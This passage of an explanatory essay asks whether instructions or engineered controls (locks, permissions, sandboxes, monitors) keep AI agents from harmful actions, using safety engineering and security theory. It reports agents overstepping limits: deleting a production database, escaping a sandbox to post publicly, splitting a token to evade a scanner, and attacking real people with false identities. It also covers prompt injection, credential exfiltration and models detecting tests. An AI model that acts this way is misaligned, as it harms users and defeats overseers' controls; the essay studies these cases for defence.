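Partial observation also makes a supervisor harder to compute. Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* that the problem is then intractable in general, so the computation can become impractical for large systems.

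Some devices can cause events as well as block them. Reniers and Cai extend the theory to supervisors that can force certain events to happen before an uncontrollable one does. An emergency shutdown, for example, cannot prevent a pressure surge, but it can close a valve before the surge reaches the vessel.

### What a rule changes

The basic model cannot represent a rule, because it specifies which actions are possible but not how likely they are. To include one, let p be the probability that someone attempts action *a* after history w. The action then happens with probability p if *a* is in the action set A(w), and with probability 0 otherwise. A rule lowers p without changing A(w), whereas a lock removes *a* from A(w), so the probability that *a* happens is 0 whatever the value of p.

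For a perfectly obedient colleague, p = 0 and a sign is as good as a lock. But this is an assumption about the colleague, and it must also hold for his replacement, for a visiting contractor, and for the colleague himself at the end of a double shift. A modeller could build his obedience into the plant by deleting *open* from state 3, but this would only hide the assumption. Ramadge and Wonham avoid this problem by defining L as the sequences that are physically possible.

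A small p also adds up. If each opportunity carries the same chance p of a violation, and the opportunities are independent, then the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1 per cent and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Opportunities | Violation rate 0.1% | Violation rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
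| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

These rates are illustrative, not measurements of any person or model. To keep the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 opportunities below 1 per cent, the rate would have to be no higher than about one in 100,000. The result also depends on what counts as an opportunity. A coding agent may make thousands of tool calls that don't involve a production database, so n is the number of occasions on which it might plausibly delete one. That number is usually much smaller than the number of tool calls, and harder to count.

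### When opportunities are not independent

Independence is a strong assumption. If each opportunity has a 0.1 per cent chance of a violation, the expected number of violations in 1,000 opportunities is one, whether or not the violations are independent. But the chance of at least one violation can be anywhere from 0.1 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on how violations cluster.

Suppose one installation in ten has a badly worded prompt that gives a 1 per cent violation rate, while the other nine never violate the rule. The average rate is still 0.1 per cent. Over 1,000 opportunities, each installation with the bad prompt will almost certainly violate the rule at least once, so an installation picked at random has about a 10 per cent chance of a violation, rather than 63 per cent. The installations with the bad prompt will average ten violations each.

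This clustering benefits someone who runs one installation without knowing which kind it is, but for the supplier of all the installations, it means that many customers suffer together. It also makes testing less informative, since a thousand clean tests on a good installation provide no evidence about the bad ones. Opportunities can also be linked over time. Bridges and colleagues warned that whatever caused an operator's first error may persist, and an agent that has misread its task may repeat the same mistake on every attempt until someone corrects it. If an attacker chooses the opportunities, the average rate hardly matters, because the attacker will look for the cases in which the rule fails.

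Locks also fail, but often in a different pattern. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that an administrator gave an agent's token the power to delete, and the token does not change afterwards. The chance that any of 1,000 attempted deletions succeeds is still 0.1 per cent, because the attempts either all succeed or all fail. The sign has the same failure rate per attempt, but if its failures are independent, the chance of at least one accident in 1,000 attempts is 63 per cent. Locks that people remove and refit for every job have less of an advantage over signs, because people may forget to refit them each time.

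### Regimentation and enforcement

Researchers who design rules for communities of software agents make the same distinction under different names. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007) use the term "regimentation", taken from a 1993 chapter by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, for making it impossible to violate a norm. Under enforcement, agents can still violate the norm, and the institution detects violations and responds to them. An online shop regiments payment by refusing to deliver until the customer has authorised a charge to a card. A tax office can't make evasion impossible, so it has to use enforcement.

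Enforcing a rule requires further rules. Grossi and colleagues illustrate this with the Spanish transplant organisation, which may not use racial data to allocate organs. A second rule requires inspectors to make random checks, say every two months, and a third imposes a fine on a hospital that breaks the first. But inspectors can also neglect their duties, so their work may need checking too. The sequence ends only at a level that the institution has regimented, or at one where it ignores violations.

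A chess match can be run in three ways. A chess program can prevent players from moving a rook diagonally. With a flawless automatic referee, players can make the illegal move but always face the consequences. With a human referee, a player may get away with it, so the match also needs a committee that can annul the result.

Grossi and colleagues think one level of enforcement is enough in a system of software agents, because the designers can program the referees to do exactly what they should. They acknowledge that this assumption might not last. It doesn't hold if the referee is a language model, such as a second AI agent that approves the first agent's actions, so someone has to check the referee too.

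The paper also gives reasons for leaving violations possible. Regimentation can make ordinary business too slow. For example, a postal service could prevent the delivery of damaged parcels by making every recipient open theirs in front of the courier, but few customers would want that. Some violations are also useful, and an agent that can break a rule but doesn't gives others a reason to trust it.

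Sanctions work only on agents that want to avoid them. Grossi and colleagues note that a ban has no effect on an agent that doesn't need access, and that probation makes little sense for most software. A fine is unlikely to deter a language model, which has no money and may have no record of the penalty in its next session. It could deter the model's owner, but the owner doesn't choose the next tool call. In Grossi and colleagues' terms, a prohibition in a system prompt is neither regimented nor enforced if nobody monitors compliance.

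### Masking and penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here "policy" has a third meaning, a function that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Many games have actions that are invalid in some states, such as buying an item without enough gold. Developers can subtract points when the program tries an invalid action (a penalty) or prevent it from choosing the action at all (masking).

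Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, explain how masking works. A neural network gives each action a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Four actions with equal scores get 0.25 each. If the third is invalid, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the formula. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. (Strictly, the third is not quite zero, but it is too small to matter.)

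They compared the two methods in a simple strategy game, in which the program earned points by sending a worker to harvest resources. They ran each setting four times, training for 500,000 steps each time. A random choice of which unit to command was valid 12.5 per cent of the time on the smallest map and about 0.3 per cent of the time on the largest.

| Map | Best average score with a penalty or none | Score with masking | Score after removing the mask |
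|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17.4 |

The second column gives the best of four settings, with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point. Penalties taught the program to choose almost no invalid units in eleven of the twelve combinations of map and non-zero penalty. But on the larger maps it also harvested almost nothing. The largest penalty seems to have discouraged the program from exploring, and with that penalty it scored zero even on the smallest map.

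The last column is the most relevant to bypassed controls. It shows how programs that Huang and Ontañón trained with the mask performed without it. On the largest map, such a program chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a game of at most 200 steps. It had not learned to avoid invalid units, because masking removes the training signal for masked actions. Despite such errors, these programs still scored far higher than the penalised ones on the larger maps. By analogy, an agent that has always worked behind a block may behave badly if someone removes the block.

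The experiment used only one task in one small game, and the programs started with no knowledge, so they could learn about a penalty only by receiving it. A language model can read a prohibition before it acts, but the result doesn't show how often it will comply. The paper also cites earlier work in which designers shrank a program's set of actions by hand and sometimes made its task harder to solve.

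### What a monitor that halts execution can enforce

Software often blocks actions with a monitor, which watches a program's steps and stops it if the next one would break a policy. Firewalls work this way, and so do most of the protections in operating systems. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies such a monitor can enforce. The monitor knows only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. A policy is therefore beyond it unless the policy meets three conditions:

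1. One can judge each run of the program separately, without comparing it to other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can put it right.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, meaning that some specified "bad thing" never happens. The term is more technical than "safety" in a factory. Applied to a company's AI agent, Schneider's analysis gives these results:

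| Policy | Enforceable by halting? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never delete the production database | Yes | The monitor stops the agent before the deletion |
| Send no messages after reading a customer file | Yes | The monitor only has to remember whether the agent has read one |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | However late it is, an answer could still come |
| Back up the database every 24 hours | No | The monitor can stop the agent but not the clock |
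| Let outputs reveal nothing about customer data | Not exactly | This depends on what the agent would have output if the data had been different |

The backup policy meets all three conditions, but a monitor still can't enforce it this way because the passage of time is an uncontrollable event in Ramadge and Wonham's terms. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Schneider's result also applies only to monitors that halt a program. Monitors that can insert or suppress individual actions can enforce some additional policies.

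When a monitor can't enforce a policy, a company can often substitute one that the monitor can enforce. A monitor can't guarantee a nightly backup by halting the agent, but it can block any deletion unless a recent backup exists. To keep customer data from leaking, it can block all messages after the agent has read a customer file. The substitute is stricter than the original aim and will block some harmless messages, and in the extreme case, a monitor that lets nothing run satisfies every safety property.

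Schneider adds two practical requirements. The program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must catch every way of performing the forbidden action. To enforce a ban on sending messages, someone must find every way the system can send one, and Schneider warns that some may be deep inside the system. The same requirements apply to the policy engines that check an AI agent's tool calls.

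### Permission and authority

Even a complete block on an action may leave its effect possible. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a thesis on combining programs safely, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions are what the access rules let the program do directly, while authority is everything it can bring about, including through other programs that act on its requests. If program A lacks permission to write to a file but program B will write whatever A sends it to that file, A still has authority over the file.

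The PocketOS agent's authority went far beyond its permissions. It had permission to read files, and one of those files held a Railway token that gave it the authority to delete the database. Making destructive git commands impossible to run, instead of just forbidding them, would not have removed that authority.

One possible remedy is to use the automaton to specify the state to avoid, not just the action to block. K excludes every history that ends with the valve open and the fitter at work, however the plant got there. If the pipe had a second steam supply, a modeller would include it, and the controllability test would then show that the padlock was not enough. But the test covers only the routes in the model. Ramadge and Wonham note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and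 nobody is likely to draw a full automaton for an agent with internet access.

Miller's principle of least authority is to give each program only the authority its task requires. An agent that never receives a token for the production account can't use one, even if nobody has listed everything the token could do. Miller defined permission and authority informally, and *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposed formal definitions. It distinguishes a program's current authority from what it may eventually acquire, which matters for an agent that can search for credentials.

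Authority can also depend on how an intermediary behaves. If a deployment script runs any command it receives, an agent that can call the script can do everything the script can do, but it can do less if the script refuses deletions. The intermediary may also be a person. An agent that cannot delete the database itself can ask an employee who can, and the outcome then depends on whether she agrees.

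## Instructions, training and approval prompts as rules for AI agents

An operator who wants to stop an AI agent from deleting a production database can prohibit this in the system prompt or in the task, and can choose a model whose developer trained it to avoid destructive acts. In the notation used above, all three measures lower p, the probability that the model requests the deletion, and leave the action set A(w) unchanged. An approval prompt instead makes the harness hold the request until someone answers. Several organisations published figures in 2026 that help show how much protection each measure gives.

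### How instructions and training work

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens. It calculates the probability of every possible next token from the text it has received and from its weights, the numbers set by training. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness. The operator's system prompt and the user's task instructions are both part of the text, so they shift the probabilities towards compliant output. Safety training changes the weights, so it has an effect even when there is no relevant instruction.

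Anthropic's May 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* says that system prompts, training and classifiers (models that label text or actions as acceptable or not) "shape only what the agent tends to do". *Agentic security*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, adds that the same prompt can produce a compliant response to one request and a violation on the next.

Instructions can also become less effective during a long job. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model specifically to remember them improved its behavior. This is partly because a model can take in only so much text, so harnesses often replace the earlier conversation with the model's own summary, which may only paraphrase a user's instruction.

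### "The model is never the control"

In a chapter of the 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook from the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists argue against relying on instructions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes them as writing that "the model is never the control" and that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

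Rittenhouse and Johnson give the example of an agent that answers questions from company records, with a system prompt telling it to show each user only what that user may see. Someone may persuade the model to show more. They would instead have the database apply the user's own permissions to each query, so the model never receives the forbidden records and cannot disclose them.

AWS sells products for this kind of work, but its argument doesn't depend on whose products a company buys. It uses the word "control" more narrowly than Manheim and Homewood, who count a system prompt as a control. Anthropic avoids the dispute over the word and recommends that engineers first limit what the agent can reach, then use prompts and training to steer it within those limits. Anthropic still calls its model-level defences strong, and some of its figures support that.

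### Attack rates and a phishing exercise

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a code file. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time when attackers had a single attempt, and about 5 to 6 per cent of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt each one.

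If the attempts were independent, a rate of 0.1 per cent would give a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 100. The measured figure is lower, even though the attackers were learning as they went. This could mean that failures are concentrated in a few vulnerable cases, while many others withstand any number of attempts. Rounding could also explain the gap, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.06 per cent would be low enough. Either way, quoting only the single-attempt figure understates the risk from a persistent attacker more than fiftyfold.

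Anthropic also describes a much worse result from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included, among routine set-up steps, a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. When the same prompt was tested, Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 trials.

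The model was obeying the user, whom it is supposed to help, and Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach. The exercise also shows how much a compliance rate depends on the situation. Anthropic's two figures concern different tests and perhaps different models, but nobody could have predicted 24 failures in 25 from a benchmark score of 0.1 per cent.

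### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is partly an engineered control and partly a rule. The harness blocks the action until the user approves it, but the user may be tired or in a hurry when deciding.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93 per cent of permission prompts. To judge whether the prompts work as a control, one needs the share of *dangerous* requests that users refuse, which Anthropic does not report and which cannot be worked out from the approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten are dangerous. A careful user who refuses all ten, along with 60 harmless requests that she doesn't want, has the same 93 per cent approval rate as a careless user who refuses 70 at random and, on average, lets through more than nine of the dangerous ones.

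Changes in users' behaviour are better evidence of inattention. According to Anthropic, users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, and this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones. They also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, so some had apparently switched from reviewing each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. But stepping in requires the user to notice that something is going wrong, which gets harder as agents write longer and more complicated commands.

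Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) credits a control-room operator with a tenfold reduction in risk partly because her alarm is distinctive and means that something has gone wrong. An approval prompt that appears for every file edit is more like an alarm that sounds all day. One remedy is to ask less often. Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where most actions need no approval, and the number of prompts fell by 84 per cent. Rittenhouse and Johnson would send only high-impact actions to a person, regardless of the system's confidence that they are safe.

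The user must also be able to judge the request. Anthropic started with approvals for Claude Code because most of the product's users are programmers, who can read the commands. For Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, it chose stronger isolation because many users could not tell a harmless command from a destructive one.

Another remedy is to let software decide. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a model-based classifier to approve or block commands. By Anthropic's figures, it stops about 83 per cent of overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted) and wrongly blocks about 0.4 per cent of harmless commands. In LOPA's terms, the 17 per cent it misses gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.17. This cuts the frequency of harm about sixfold, short of the tenfold reduction that LOPA requires of a protection layer. Anthropic describes auto mode as a layer to use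 inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for the sandbox.

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a danger that no single request reveals. OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the model's command because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI says that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result no one would have approved. It has since added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it so that the user can decide whether to continue.

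### Three incidents, and what the agents had been told

Reports of agents "ignoring instructions" often leave out what the instructions were. In three well-documented cases, accounts from the people involved give a fairly good idea of the instructions. Only one is a simple case of an agent breaking an explicit rule that nothing enforced.

Replit's AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database in July 2025. Besides declaring a code freeze, Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist (2025) relays screenshots he posted in which the agent's output acknowledged a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which matches his account of his instructions.

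The rule had also failed before. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin wrote that he had gone back to work with Replit on the day of the deletion "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". A plant whose operators constantly ignored a sign would have to stop relying on it. Lemkin, who was trying out the product, kept working while the agent still had access to the live database. A mechanism, Replit's rollback feature, saved the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described the feature, which restores an earlier version of a project, including its database.

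The second case happened inside OpenAI, which disclosed it in July 2026. Staff set a new long-running model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace messaging service. But the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead.

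Here a sandbox was supposed to back up the instruction by blocking outside access, but OpenAI says the model found a way round it in about an hour. Earlier models had also tried to submit to GitHub but gave up when the sandbox stopped them, so from outside they would have looked obedient. OpenAI quickly withdrew this model's submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

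The third case is the most serious and involved the weakest rule. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. An agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and used false identities to push for its acceptance. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

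Seventeen of the actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent), and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. No agent escaped from a sandbox.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the system prompt these agents were given. The prompt is mostly advice on solving such puzzles, including not to give up if the first approach fails, and it does not mention outsiders. The task listed which networks were in scope and which were not, but UK AISI acknowledges that nobody specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. UK AISI says that before the incident it was not clear that models with alignment training (training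 to act as their developers and users intend) needed such instructions. In some runs, a configuration error also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the puzzle within the permitted scope, but agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too.

So AISI had relied on training and a list of networks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled filters. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* calls the prompt the only primary boundary on the agents' behaviour. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits.

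*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) uses theories from criminology to study this incident and others at OpenAI and Anthropic. Lemieux and Abouzeid borrow Robert Merton's idea that people "innovate" when they have a strongly emphasised goal and no legitimate way to reach it, and find the same structure in the agents' behaviour without attributing motives to them. On this view, a hard task and a prompt that urges persistence make an agent more likely to break its other rules. They also warn that we know only about incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so the cases cannot show how often agents break rules.

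### Would an explicit prohibition have worked?

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI later tested something close to this. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 had been working from during the worst incident, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. The original summary had wrongly used words such as "persona" for the real people involved. The researchers corrected this wording and then added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the outsiders were real, had no connection with the exercise and were outside its authorised scope.

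With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 trials. After the researchers added a section with explicit instructions not to attack these people and to undo anything already done to them, it carried on in three of 25.

A direct order stopped the model in 22 of 25 trials, which is a large effect given that facts about who was real and what was in scope did not stop it at all. Rittenhouse and Johnson argue for cutting agents off automatically partly because an agent shown a warning will not stop to reconsider as a person would, and this result counts against that reason, since the model usually did. But it failed to stop in three trials, or 12 per cent, and with so few trials the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 3 and 31 per cent. The researchers also note that such an order would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary. The summary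 still listed the next steps of the attack, so the model again had conflicting text.

The same experiment implies that asking a model about a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow it. As the researchers added clarifications, Mythos 5 increasingly answered, when asked directly, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued in situations where they said that doing so would cause harm, although the size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the researchers worded the question.

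### Could a model's obedience count as a protection layer?

Whether a model's obedience can meet LOPA's conditions for a protection layer depends first on where the trouble starts.

Suppose the sequence starts with the model, when a coding agent misreads its task and requests the deletion of a production database despite an instruction not to. The instruction has already failed by then, just as the rule about the marked level had failed when the tanker driver pumped past it, so the instruction does not count as a separate layer.

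Suppose a user pastes in a script without noticing that it deletes the production database, and the system prompt tells the model to refuse such deletions. Much like the control-room operator, the model is in a position to catch someone else's mistake. Its refusal could in principle count as reducing the risk by a factor of ten. Opus 4.7 would meet that standard on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attacks failed at least 94 per cent of the time even with 100 attempts. Claude would have fallen far short of it in the phishing exercise, which also began with a person's mistake.

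Models are much easier to test repeatedly than people. If a safeguard passes 29 independent tests in a row, there is 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than a tenth of the time. Showing that it fails less than a hundredth of the time takes 299 tests. A chemical plant would need weeks to run that many drills, but a company can run them on a model overnight. The difficulty is making the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's existing evaluations missed the behaviour that led it to suspend its long-running model, partly because real jobs lasted much longer than the tests.

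A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a stated target, and recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the reasoning the models wrote when they stopped short of doing so. The table lists each developer's models roughly in order of release.

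| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic: Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
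| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Mythos 5 wrote in only 2 per cent of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, whereas later Anthropic models did so much more often. The later models' low rates may therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both, and the researchers say they cannot tell which. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its results were fabricated, so its rate of 32 per cent may overstate what it would do on the real internet. A plant manager would have similar trouble interpreting a drill if the operators knew the alarm was fake.

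GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage (the zero in the right-hand column), mainly because it ran into obstacles, like the earlier OpenAI models that gave up on GitHub. An analyst who attributed that zero to obedience would be surprised when a more capable model got past those obstacles.

### Shared failures

Companies often run many copies of the same model, or use a second copy to check the first. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of dangerous requests. If two copies failed independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. But if 8 per cent of dangerous requests are of a kind that every copy accepts, at least that many will get past both, and the second check will add almost nothing. The phishing prompt that worked 24 times in 25 seems to have been a request of that kind. Bridges and Clark count a shift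 of operators only once because colleagues trust one another, and an analyst has at least as much reason to be cautious about copies of one model.

Copies can also affect one another. During the AISI exercise, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials, and agents in other, supposedly separate runs found and used them. Chaos Labs reports that the only GPT-5.6 Sol run that misbehaved used an access token that a Mythos 5 run had exposed. Using models from different developers should reduce the blind spots they share, but their failures are not independent if they can access the same systems.

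### Falling failure rates and human rule-breaking

Defenders of instructions and training can reply that models are getting better at following them. Among Anthropic's models, the rate in AISI's simulations fell from 60 per cent to 1 per cent or less within months. OpenAI trained its long-running model to retain instructions, added monitoring, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. These results are reasons for optimism, though the reservation about test awareness still applies.

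However, the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 before it fell, and it rose with each of the three OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may explain part of the increases, because newer models could get past practical obstacles that had stopped earlier ones. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* relays a Guardian report that researchers documented nearly 700 cases of agents acting against users' orders in ordinary use, with a fivefold rise in reported misbehaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. Many more people were using agents by the end of that period, so the rise does not show that the failure rate per task went up.

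Another reply is that people break rules too. Bridges and Clark put human error at about one in 100 tasks, even under good conditions. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had rates of 1 and 0.3 per cent in a test designed to tempt them, which compares well with the human figure, as far as such different tasks can be compared. If a model had passed equally good tests, it would be inconsistent to accept a human operator's response as a safeguard but dismiss the model's out of hand.

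LOPA counts people's obedience to a prohibition only in the initiating frequency, and the same treatment would suit a model's obedience. If an operator's own records showed that a new version requested forbidden deletions once in 10,000 tasks, compared with once in 1,000 for the old one, the operator could claim a tenfold lower initiating frequency. That is as large a reduction as is usually credited to a person's response to an alarm. The operator would have to measure again after every update. An update reaches every copy at once, so a developer can correct a fault everywhere in a day, which no employer can do with its staff, but can also introduce one just as quickly.

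## Tool removal, permissions, sandboxes and policy engines for AI agents

Instructing or training an agent not to delete a production database doesn't remove its ability to do so. A company can also remove that ability, or add safeguards in code that work regardless of what the model requests. For example, it can withhold the credential, cut the network connection, check each tool call, or halt the agent once something looks wrong. These are all engineered controls, but some leave an agent many more ways around them than others.

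### Anderson's reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such code since 1972, when James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor. This is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource, such as a file, and refuses any attempt that the access rules do not allow. Anderson set three conditions for it, and the first two match Schneider's practical requirements:

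1. The program cannot tamper with the monitor.
2. The system invokes the monitor on every access, with no way round it.
3. The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

A prohibition in a system prompt fails the first condition because the model it is meant to restrain also interprets it. Many software guardrails also fail this condition. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that developers often build checks into the agent's own process, where an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them.

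The second condition is usually the hardest to meet. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) define an "execution boundary" as the last point at which a system can refuse a proposed action before it affects anything outside the system. They add that the way a company sets up its systems determines whether every route to the effect crosses that boundary.

A check can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers told Anthropic about flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code ran a hook from a downloaded project's settings file at start-up, before it asked whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic recommends hooks for blocking actions, so an attacker could run code through a mechanism meant for protection. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer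 before reading a project's settings.

### Six measures for one database

The table ranks six measures that could protect the production database, from strongest to weakest. The order is a rule of thumb, because a carelessly implemented measure can protect less than a careful one ranked below it.

| Measure | Where the check runs | Who can change it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
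| The agent has no tool or credential that can delete | At the database or hosting server, which rejects requests without a valid credential | Whoever issues credentials | The agent finds a stray credential, and the server obeys it |
| The agent's account is read-only | At the database server | The database administrator | The account has more rights than anyone realised, and the deletion runs |
| A sandbox or virtual machine cuts off the path | In the operating system, or in the software that runs the virtual machine | Whoever configures the machine, sometimes the user | The agent can reach whatever the surrounding machine can reach |
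| An allowlist limits destinations | In a proxy, a program that relays network traffic | Whoever edits the list | A harmful request goes to an approved address |
| A policy engine checks each call | Between the harness and the tool | Whoever writes the policies | A harmful call matches no prohibition, or takes a route the engine does not cover |
| A monitor stops the agent after it starts | Beside the agent, while it runs | Whoever operates the monitor | The deletion is complete before the stop takes effect |

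### Withholding the tool or the credential

An agent without a credential cannot delete the database, however it words the command, because the server rejects any command sent without one. The same check protects the database from the rest of the internet, so it has usually been tested far more than anything a company writes for one agent.

Removing a delete function from an agent's list of tools achieves less if the agent can still run code. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the company supervises. A coding agent could likewise write its own database request. The credentials the agent can use therefore matter more than its list of tools, and, as the PocketOS case showed, the company has to know where all its credentials are.

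Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the password store on the user's computer. The agent's code runs in an isolated environment that receives a separate token with narrower permissions. This token lasts for one session and can be revoked without affecting the user's own access. If the agent searches its files, it can find only that token, unless the user has left another in a shared folder.

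The drawback is that somebody else must do the legitimate deletions, such as when a customer asks the company to erase her records. The company could give the agent a tool that erases one customer's records at a time. An agent that misread its task could still empty the database by using the tool repeatedly, so the tool would also need a limit on how many records it erases in a day.

### Read-only accounts

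Most agents that work with a database need to read it. If an agent uses a read-only account, the server checks each command against the account's rights and refuses any that would change the database. Anthropic says that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to production.

The server makes this check on the operation itself, just before running it, so unusual wording makes no difference. But a database can contain stored functions, small programs that users call by name, and some of these run with the rights of the person who wrote them. If one of them deletes old records, an account with only read permission may still be able to delete those records by calling it. In Miller's terms, the account lacks the permission to delete but has the authority.

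A read-only database account would also not have protected PocketOS, because the agent's command removed the storage underneath the database without using a database account. An agent that can read all the records can still disclose them, which for many companies would be as bad as losing them.

Anthropic offers a similar choice for files. A user can give Claude Cowork read-only access to a folder, read and write access, or write access without deletion. The third mode leaves the agent more useful than read-only access does, but presumably still allows it to overwrite a file with worthless content, so anyone who relies on this mode also needs backups.

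### Sandboxes and virtual machines

If an agent must run its own code, the company can limit where that code runs. A sandbox restricts what a program can do within the computer's ordinary operating system. A virtual machine isolates the program further by simulating a separate computer with its own operating system and files, so a fault inside it is less likely to affect the real computer.

A sandbox's protection depends heavily on who can make exceptions, and Anthropic's products differ on this. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. A persuasive malicious prompt, or a tired user who clicks "allow", can get a command to run without them. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

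Under the stricter design, the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this barely affected security, because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network that the agent's code can use. It also moved out the local connectors, which are programs that link the model to other software on the computer, such as a database. What the agent can do through a database connector therefore depends on the connector's own permissions and is no longer restricted by the virtual machine.

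Isolation can also hide what the agent is doing. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic has so far responded by letting administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company may therefore have to choose between stronger isolation and better monitoring.

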